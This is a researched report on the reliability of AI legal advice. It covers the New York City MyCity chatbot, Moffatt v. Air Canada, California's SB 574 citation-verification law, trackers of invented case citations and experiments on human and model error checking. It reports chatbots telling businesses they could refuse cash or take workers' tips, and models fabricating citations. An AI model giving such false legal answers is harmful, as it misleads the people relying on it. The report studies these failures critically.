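These failures are less discouraging than they sound, because the researchers judged both remedies by accuracy. The Llama models already got about 92% of the insensitive cases right, so a remedy that made them rely on the rule instead of a hint could appear to do nothing in those cases.

### Amended and unusual rules

A model that checks compliance from memory can reach the right verdict when the rule that applies is the one it learned in training, but it can make mistakes when the two differ. For example, European data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator. Suppose a customer's contract requires notice within 24 hours, and the company gives it after 48. A model that relies on the 72-hour limit would approve the delay, even if it had been given the contract.

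An amendment creates the same risk, because the older version usually makes up more of the training data. As with rare contract clauses, the problem would barely affect average accuracy.

Sadhu and colleagues tested reversed rules rather than real amendments, and the reversed rules are a poor substitute. A model may follow a plausible change, such as a shorter deadline, more readily than an absurd one, such as a duty to keep personal data insecure.

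Models can also rely too heavily on the supplied text. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that misleading legal citations swayed larger reasoning models more easily than the smaller Llama 3.1. If a search tool retrieves last year's version of a rule, such a model may follow it even when it has learned the current one. A company therefore has to check both that it supplies the right version and that the model uses it.

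### Answers that change with the wording

A model's verdicts can depend on how the question is phrased even when they barely depend on the rule. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each dispute in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another put "no" first, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered. All nine wordings produced the same judgment in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

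That figure overstates the problem for a company that asks plain questions. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that a customer is not covered. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments were unanimous in 33% of combinations. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

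Consistent judgments could still be wrong. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through her floor, and her policy covers water damage from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of the people surveyed did. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still diverged from human judgments.

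In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) measured how often verdicts changed when the rule changed, using rewording as a baseline, on 30 human rights cases per model. Asking about the ban on torture instead of the right to private life changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, depending on the model, while rewording the question changed 14% to 23%. The legal provision therefore did affect verdicts, but part of the apparent effect came from the models' instability under rewording. Across four datasets, the models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, far more consistently than their verdicts changed when the authority did. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the rule cited.

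### Ratings close to those of legal experts

The best evidence in the models' favor comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring or exam supervision. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act, and the researchers steered two thirds of them towards a violation. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models rated the excerpts on the same scale, with the article's text in the prompt.

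Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 was about as close, with an average difference of 0.45 points. Some models were too lenient. The smaller o3 mini rated 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other respects.

The experts' ratings were an imperfect standard too. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. The experts rated one excerpt 1, 5 and 5. The excerpts are also synthetic, and another language model may detect their flaws more easily than those in a real company's files.

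These results are compatible with the deletion experiment. Marino and colleagues showed that a model can reach roughly the same verdict as lawyers, but they did not test whether the rating depended on the article by removing it. They describe the benchmark as a snapshot from September 2025, so it cannot measure how the same models would handle the amendments of July 2026.

### How a company could run the test

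A company can repeat the experiment on its own system with a few dozen past cases and a lawyer's help. The lawyer should alter each rule realistically, so that the correct verdict clearly changes. For a breach reported to the regulator after 48 hours, the versions might look like this.

| Version of the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours | Compliant |
| The same limit in different words | Compliant |
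| Report within 24 hours | Non-compliant |
| No rule | Cannot decide |

The prompt should contain the full rule and allow the last answer. About half of the cases should change from compliant to non-compliant and the rest from non-compliant to compliant. Otherwise, a model that becomes stricter whenever the text looks unfamiliar could pass. The company should also run the original version twice to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

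If the model follows the altered rule in all of 60 varied cases, its true failure rate is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence, by the Rule of Three. If it keeps the old verdict in ten of them, the company knows which rules its staff must check by hand. A new model version or a rewritten prompt can change the result, so the company would have to repeat the test after either change.

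## New York City's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023 as part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The owner of a small restaurant doesn't have the lawyer and few dozen past cases that a company could use to test whether a model follows the rules it receives, and may assume that an official tool has already passed such a test. The city took the chatbot down in early February 2026, after journalists had found answers that would lead a business to break the law.

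### Three wrong answers

The Markup's March 2024 investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, compared the chatbot's answers with the rules. The date of the voucher rule comes from Quartz.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must a landlord accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Turning tenants away because of a lawful source of income has been illegal since 2008, with an exception for some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
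| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no city regulation requires businesses to accept it | A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept cash |
| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | An employer can't take tips, though it can sometimes count them toward the minimum wage |

The city published little about how the chatbot worked, so the cause of these errors is uncertain. The first two answers would be correct in many other parts of the United States, because no federal law generally requires landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash. The model may therefore have missed the local rule and given the usual American answer. This doesn't explain the answer on tips, which is wrong under federal law too.

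The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it wrongly told all ten "no". Ten wrong answers out of ten suggest, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot was wrong at least 74% of the time on this question. However, the reporters chose which subjects to test, so their results can't be used to estimate the chatbot's overall error rate.

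### Warnings and retests

The page originally carried a small note that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It also described the chatbot as trained to provide official business information and suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had none.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix it. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) describes a new warning that called the tool "a beta product" and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. Other newsrooms repeated the test that spring. Quartz got a correct answer on vouchers and a wrong one on tips, and *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported further errors about when an employer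 may fire a worker.

A warning like this doesn't make the answers more accurate. A restaurant owner who asks whether she may refuse cash is asking for legal advice, regardless of how the service is labeled. If she has to read the official rules afterward, the chatbot mainly helps her find the right page, and only when it supplies a link.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent responses. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked the identical question again. It failed on a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered one about a "5 year old kid". People still learning English would be more likely to run into this problem with word order.

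These examples are refusals, which are less dangerous than answers telling business owners they can do something illegal. After the first reports, the city had apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. This reduces false answers but leaves more people without the information they asked for.

The technology office said that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. According to the auditors, the office based this rate on the prompts it recorded, and using all the questions asked would lower the figure to between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors seem to have counted every unrecorded question as a failure, so their range may be too low. But the city's own reports listed no inconsistent responses that month, although the auditors found some by asking a question twice.

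The auditors and the city also disagreed about user satisfaction. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported negative feedback on 71% of rated answers, while the city reported it on about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages appear to be based on the same negative ratings. Neither is a good measure of legal accuracy, because a landlord who wants to refuse vouchers may give a good rating to an incorrect answer that says he can.

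Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and the cost of maintaining it was unclear. By 4 February, the chatbot's page displayed a notice that the "beta test has ended".

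Nobody knows whether any business acted on one of the chatbot's wrong answers. If one did, the fact that the chatbot belonged to a government would heavily affect its chance of recovering any loss.

### A customer's claim against Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded requests made after travel.

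In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care over it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship as airline and customer. It rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of that website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

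The decision is narrower than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada did not say what kind of software it used, so the decision does not show that the chatbot was a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms without producing them, which left open whether a well-drafted exclusion would have protected it. A prominent warning beside the chat might also have made Moffatt's reliance seem less reasonable.

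### When the mistaken adviser is the government

In March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, said of the Air Canada dispute at a panel discussion, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government had to keep the public's trust, but the remark also comes close to describing liability under American law, which generally doesn't make governments pay when they give people wrong information.

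The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He could lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job in one year. Before Congress changed the law in 1982, he would have had to earn that much two years in a row. In 1986 Richmond wanted to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old rule and gave him an outdated official form that confirmed it. Richmond earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

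Richmond argued for estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Court rejected his argument because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and the statute denied him this money. If estoppel applied, officials could change the law by misdescribing it. Richmond also couldn't have sued for negligent misrepresentation, the claim that Moffatt won, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of wrongdoing excludes misrepresentation.

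The Court also predicted that liability would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who can't afford a lawyer would suffer most. This argument is partly weaker for a chatbot, because the Court was thinking of hundreds of thousands of employees whom no government can fully control, whereas a city can test one program before releasing it. But a single error in that program can reach thousands of people, so liability could cost far more. New York ended up providing less advice even though no court had ordered it to pay.

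Richmond concerns federal money and doesn't directly govern claims against a city, but New York's courts are similarly strict. In Parkview Associates v. City of New York (1988), the state's highest court let the city enforce a height limit against a Manhattan developer even though the city had issued a permit for a taller building. The owner eventually had to remove 12 floors. Someone who sues a city in New York State for negligence must also normally show that the city owed a duty to that person in particular, and a chatbot open to everybody may not create such a duty.

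### What a business owner could still argue

If a restaurant owner reads that she may take a share of the tips, and takes $100 a week for a year, she owes her workers $5,200. A promise by the city could not cancel that debt, because the money belongs to the workers and the rule is state law. Richmond had a similar problem, because the Navy gave the advice but a different agency ran the pension program.

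Reliance on official advice is a better defense against a penalty than against the underlying debt. New York law can double what the restaurant owner owes unless she proves she had a good-faith basis for believing she complied. A saved copy of the chatbot's answer would be her best evidence, but the workers' lawyer would point to the warning on the same page. The city was already well protected against paying damages, so its warning may in practice have mostly weakened the defenses of the people who used the chatbot.

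If she had refused cash instead, the city could decide not to fine her. It is less clear whether a court could stop the city from fining her. The Supreme Court left open whether estoppel could ever apply against the government in cases that don't involve public money. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result in Richmond, saw "a world of difference" between ordering officials to break a statute and stopping them from using a discretionary power. He was referring to a 1973 case in which a chemical company, prosecuted for discharging waste into a river, said that official regulations had misled it. Even if such a defense succeeded, the restaurant would have to accept cash from then on.

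Legislatures sometimes protect people who rely on official advice. One statute gives American employers a defense if they followed a written interpretation from the Labor Department. In 1989, Congress also helped people who had applied late for Social Security benefits because an official misinformed them. They are treated as having applied on the date of the bad advice, or on the date they otherwise became eligible if that was later.

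Each of these arguments requires proof of what the official source said. Moffatt had a screenshot, and Richmond had the form. MyCity's chatbot could answer the same question differently the next time, and the city said it generally deleted the chatbot's data within 30 days, so a business owner who saved nothing might have no evidence.

### Simple answers to complicated rules

Official guidance can mislead people even when every sentence in it is true. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the automated tools that federal agencies use to explain the law and interviewed officials responsible for them. They call the main problem "simplexity", in which the government presents complicated law as if it were simple without simplifying the law itself.

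Their clearest example is Emma, the federal immigration agency's virtual assistant, which had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. They asked it whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months, for instance to care for a sick relative. Emma replied that travel of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. That is correct, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. The warning about this was on another page, several steps away. An immigration lawyer would probably have raised it without being asked.

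The officials were confident in their tools. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved every answer. Some believed that users did not rely on the answers, and all agreed that users had no legal right to rely on them. Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that the federal tools selected passages from prewritten text and did not use language models. An approved passage can omit something important or fail to fit the question, but the software can't invent a rule. New York's chatbot generated new sentences, so it could also invent rules.

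The usual defense of automated guidance is that many people would otherwise get none. The Internal Revenue Service answered only 11% of the calls it received in 2021, and its printed guides can run to hundreds of pages. Blank and Osofsky accept much of this argument and don't regard automated guidance as uniquely bad, but they criticize agencies for failing to recognize its drawbacks.

The reply works well for Emma, because an incomplete answer may still be better than none. It is much less convincing for the wrong answers in New York. A restaurant that already accepted cash would have stayed within the law if the chatbot had given its owner no answer. The city also had the web pages the chatbot was supposed to draw on and a general information service, 311.

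Oversimplified guidance also harms some people more than others. A taxpayer who wrongly reads that a deduction is available may face an audit, while one who wrongly reads that it is unavailable will probably never learn of the loss, because the government has no reason to challenge a return that claims too few deductions. Wealthier taxpayers can buy a lawyer's written opinion, which may protect them against some penalties even if the lawyer is wrong. In the tax cases that Blank and Osofsky examined, an automated answer often offered no such protection.

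They propose that agencies let people who reasonably relied on automated answers use them as a defense against penalties, and let users download a record of the exchange. Agencies would also publish an archive of changes to the answers. They want an answer to bind the agency when it is a general statement that doesn't depend on details the user entered. Under Richmond, a court still couldn't order a payment that a statute forbids, but an agency could stop punishing people for following its own advice.

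## California's verification law and what human checking catches

New York City told users of its chatbot to check the answers, but no law required them to. From 1 January 2027, California's Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) will require lawyers to check what generative AI writes for them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after many cases in which lawyers had cited decisions that did not exist. The law relies on lawyers to catch a model's errors, but researchers have barely tested how many they catch.

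### What SB 574 requires

SB 574 contains a rule on citations and a broader set of duties for lawyers who use AI. The citation rule is in section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11. Under the enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), no paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The rule covers every citation, including those found without AI.

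The broader duties are in the State Bar Act and apply to any lawyer who uses generative AI in legal practice. The lawyer must take "reasonable steps" to verify the output's accuracy and to correct errors in any material the lawyer uses, and must disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted to it. The lawyer may enter nonpublic information into an AI system only if access to that information is limited to the lawyer and authorized people who must keep it confidential. A lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI, and an arbitrator may not delegate any part of a decision to it.

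A lawyer must personally verify each citation. An earlier version of the bill required "the attorney" responsible for the filing to have "read and verified" each one. Lawmakers changed "the" to "an" and deleted "read", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The change to "an" probably lets lawyers who share responsibility for a filing divide the work, but they still can't delegate it to a paralegal.

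Deleting the word "read" may matter more. A lawyer can confirm within seconds that a case exists, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. If courts decide that "verified" means only that the citation is genuine, the rule will catch invented cases but miss real ones that are misdescribed. No court has yet defined "verified," according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). A lawyer who finds a case with AI still has good reason to read it, because of the broader duty to verify the accuracy of AI output.

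Taken literally, the rule would prevent people without lawyers from citing anything, because no attorney has verified their citations. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, and courts will more likely hold that the rule doesn't apply to people who represent themselves. Those people would still have to certify, like everyone else, that their legal arguments have a proper basis.

A court can sanction a lawyer who breaks the citation rule, and normally the law firm too. But a lawyer who withdraws or corrects the paper within 21 days of formal notice avoids sanctions under this section, even if the judge found the problem. As a side effect, the amendment appears to protect clients from fines for unverified citations instead of baseless legal arguments. The section protects clients from fines for violations of "paragraph (2)", which used to cover baseless arguments and now contains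 the citation rule. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* pointed this out in August, and the problem remains in the final text.

### Discovery responses, privilege logs and document review

Section 128.7 does not apply to "disclosures and discovery requests, responses, objections, and motions", and SB 574 left that exclusion in place. The State Bar Act duties have no such exclusion.

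| Material | Personal verification of citations | Reasonable steps to verify AI output | Disclosure of AI use to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief on the merits of the case | Yes | If AI helped | If AI helped |
| Motion about discovery, such as one to compel documents | No | If AI helped | If AI helped |
| Discovery response or privilege log sent to the opponent | No | If AI helped | Only if someone submits it to the court |
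| AI labels on documents that nobody produces | No | Yes | No |

Citing an invented case in a motion to compel would therefore not violate the citation rule, but a lawyer who got the case from a chatbot would probably breach the broader duty.

Only that broader duty in SB 574 has much relevance to document review. An email wrongly labeled by a model as not responsive is an inaccurate output, so a lawyer must take reasonable steps to find such errors. The law does not mention sampling, recall or elusion. Checking a random sample of the rejected documents would be the obvious way to comply, since reading all of them would defeat the purpose of using the tool.

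It is less clear whether a lawyer who lets a model make the final decision on each document has delegated the practice of law. LinkedIn used aiR in this way in Schulte. Erin Fraser, an estates lawyer whose essay ComplexDiscovery describes, warned that California courts have never settled what "the practice of law" means and that the ban on delegating it could extend to research and drafting. Arnold & Porter read the ban more narrowly, as allowing AI to assist with document review as long as the lawyer still makes the legal judgments.

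The narrower reading is more convincing, because the same section regulates how lawyers use AI to "assist" them, and those provisions would have little purpose if all such help were illegal delegation. Lawyers who write the instructions, test them and approve the result have a good argument that they kept the judgment themselves, but those who accept the software's labels without any test do not.

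The citation rule can also apply to discovery material once it is cited in a brief. For example, a lawyer might copy a sentence from a model's summary of a deposition into a brief and cite page 112 of the transcript. The rule covers "any citations" and does not limit them to legal authorities, so a responsible lawyer should check the sentence against page 112.

SB 574 does not specify what form disclosure should take or how much AI use triggers the duty to disclose. A lawyer can't tell from the text whether to mention that AI corrected a brief's grammar or selected the exhibits. According to ComplexDiscovery, it is also unclear whether California lawyers must make the disclosure in federal courts, which have their own rules.

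### Noland v. Land of the Free

The wording of the citation rule comes from Noland v. Land of the Free, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025. A lawyer had filed an appeal brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 574* (2026), repeats this figure. The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to improve his own draft and then checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He had not read the finished brief before filing it.

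The court fined him $10,000 and said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney had not "personally read and verified". It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court. The false quotations had therefore passed through several AI tools and an opposing legal team, although anyone who looked up the cases could easily have exposed them.

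### How many invented citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving content invented by AI. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such content, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed, but it omits fabrications that no judge wrote about.

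Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By June the total was 1,598, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the United Kingdom (Law Gazette, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee, who also counts suspected cases, had recorded 100 British cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

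Charlotin's case count seems to be falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, and does not regard the total as large. Lawyers and litigants have also been using AI more. Williams (2026) cites a study in *From Process to Evidence* in which software flagged AI-generated text in about 18% of sampled federal complaints in 2026, up from 1% in 2023. The error rate per AI-assisted filing may therefore have fallen faster than the count.

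The decline may be smaller than it looks, however. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if Charlotin sorts them by date of decision. But the database had only about 712 cases on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In that case, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases after that date, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Better models also don't fully explain the decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Lawyers may simply be checking more often, or using tools that search real case law.

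None of this measures how often AI-assisted filings contain subtler errors. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a good argument from an earlier filing. A brief can have these errors even if every case it cites is real, and it would then never appear in Charlotin's database.

### Opinion 512 and the English ruling in Ayinde

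The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task and has no fixed rule like California's. A lawyer may check less if earlier tests of the tool provide a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

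In June 2025, the English High Court held in Ayinde v Haringey that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before relying on them professionally. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. In Ayinde, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim over housing for a homeless man. In a second case heard with it, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

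For a brief with 20 citations, all three approaches require somebody to look up all 20, but only California specifies that a lawyer responsible for the filing must do it personally. The approaches differ more when a model summarizes 300 leases. Opinion 512 expressly allows the lawyer to rely on an earlier test, and California's "reasonable steps" standard probably does too. Ayinde concerned legal research, so it offers little guidance on this task.

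Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, identifies a weakness in any rule that scales checking to the risk. A lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not the other two. A large firm can run its own tests, while a legal aid office usually can't. California's rule at least avoids this problem for citations, because it requires a check of every citation whatever the tool's error rate.

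New York has gone further than California in one respect. Since June 2026, its judges can adopt a model rule requiring anyone who uses AI, including a person without a lawyer, to "independently ensure" that a filing contains no fabricated material. People without lawyers are responsible for most of the cases in Charlotin's database, but they are also the least able to check their filings.

### What experiments on lawyers have measured

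As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of human checking in legal work, in which lawyers review model output containing known errors and researchers record how many they find and how long they take. Several recent studies come close enough to be useful, but none provides a detection rate.

In a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students completed six legal tasks with no AI, with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1-preview) or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones. The students were responsible for the finished work, so these errors remained after whatever checking they did. The trial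 can't show how good that checking was, because the number of errors in the final memos doesn't indicate how many the students caught.

Another trial, by four law professors at the University of Minnesota, suggests that hurried use of AI can make legal work worse. About 100 students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo summarizing a legal rule from five sources, and half of them could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups then answered questions and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, all without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, reports that the revision made many of the memos slightly worse. The best students' work was the most likely to get worse when they used AI.

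The Minnesota students who had used AI for the first memo did better than the others when they later worked without it, so the trial does not show that AI prevents lawyers from learning the material. But the trial did not plant any errors. A memo can get worse because its author accepts a false statement or because the model replaces a precise sentence with a vague one, and the overall grades do not distinguish between these causes.

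*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified AI output. Students who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. This is plausible, but the survey relied on self-reports, and frequent checks can still miss errors. The same study found that models were confidently wrong up to 31.7% of the time on recent changes to Indian statutes. A student who looked only for fake cases would miss these errors.

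### Errors of omission in clinical notes

Medicine has better evidence on whether a reviewer can notice that something is missing, although the reviewers studied were mostly models. Some doctors use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model could find errors in such notes by comparing them with the transcript. They built 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

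Eight versions of the model reviewer rated the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained false content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact. Guessing would score 50%. Different wording, votes among several answers and automatic improvement of the prompt did not make detection good enough to use. The researchers suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text behind.

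This is only an analogy for legal work, and it doesn't necessarily apply to human reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite another experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, and conclude that the difference between the two rates is probably characteristic of models. But similar rates don't mean the physicians caught most errors of either kind.

A lawyer who reads only a model's memo on a point of law may also be in a worse position than someone comparing a note with a transcript. The transcript contains everything the note should reflect, but the lawyer has no comparable source, and a missing precedent could be anywhere in a database of millions of decisions. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal such omissions even in principle. An experienced specialist might still remember the missing case, but a lawyer new to the subject would not.

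### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

probability of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss it prevents > cost of the check

Suppose a model's answer has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a lawyer checking it would find the error 70% of the time, and an undetected error costs $50,000. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $50,000, or $700. At $300 an hour, the lawyer can spend up to two hours and 20 minutes on it. These numbers are illustrative, and the 70% is the hardest to justify because no experiment has measured it for lawyers.

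| Situation | Error probability | Chance of detection | Loss | Value of the check | Longest worthwhile check at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 70% | $50,000 | $700 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Error that is hard to notice | 2% | 20% | $50,000 | $200 | 40 minutes |
| Small contract | 2% | 70% | $5,000 | $70 | 14 minutes |
| Repeat check by a colleague | 0.6% | 70% | $50,000 | $210 | 42 minutes |

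In the last row, the original check has already removed 70% of the errors, so only 0.6% of answers still contain one. The row also assumes that the colleague is just as likely to find the remaining errors. These are probably harder to find, so the repeat check is worth less than $210.

A clause the model missed is often hard to notice. A lawyer who reads only the model's summary may have almost no chance of catching it, in which case even a ten-minute check wastes money. Reading the contract itself costs more but may be the only check worth paying for.

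The rule also shows why a legislature might not leave the decision to lawyers. Suppose a lawyer estimates a 1% chance that a brief contains an invented citation and considers only a fine of $10,000, as in Noland. A perfect check is worth $100 to that lawyer. Looking up 30 citations at two minutes each would take an hour and cost $300, so the lawyer would skip it. But the client may lose the appeal, and the opponent may spend hours looking for cases that don't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that courts also have to hold hearings and decide on sanctions. The check is probably worth doing when those losses are included, and SB 574 requires it in any case.

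Cheap tools affect lawyers' decisions about whether to check citations more than fines do. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free software that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Hicks, who writes for the organization, stresses that the software checks only whether a case exists, not whether the case supports the argument.

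### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that the net benefit of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. He reasons that models are unreliable and opaque and lawyers have strict duties to the court, so the more work lawyers give to a model, the more output they must check by hand.

His argument is strong for a single piece of legal research. Suppose a memo takes six hours to write without AI. If a model drafts it in 15 minutes and the lawyer spends two hours reading the cases it cites, the lawyer saves three hours and 45 minutes. If the lawyer also repeats the search to check that the model has not missed a controlling case, which takes another three and a half hours, the saving falls to 15 minutes. A lawyer who wants the larger saving has to accept some risk of a missed case.

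The productivity gains in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues do not refute this, because they account only for the checking the students chose to do. Students using o1-preview evidently did not check enough to remove every hallucination.

Yuvaraj's argument is much weaker for large collections of documents, where a random sample can replace a complete check. In the Redgrave experiment, even with a random sample as large as the Cerebras agreement requires, the aiR review would have taken less than a tenth as many hours as the human-led review. A collection ten times as large would need a sample of about the same size.

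A firm that produces hundreds of similar memos can check 50 of them thoroughly to estimate how often its tool fails. Williams doubts that sampling helps with generated documents, because a judgment about one memo does not carry over to another, and the sample indeed would not show which of the other memos are wrong. But it would provide the error probability that the firm needs to apply the cost rule and that Opinion 512 assumes a lawyer can learn.

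### Whether a second model finds what the first one missed

Lawyers can also have another model check the work, which is far cheaper than an hour of their own time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, which could search for sources and took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, had the best result, with a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly three in five of its alarms were false.

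The alarms are still useful if a lawyer investigates each one, because they included most of the planted errors. But all the models did poorly on the subtler kinds of error. Many court decisions are also available only in subscription databases that the models could not search, so a model may report a genuine case as fake because it can't find it.

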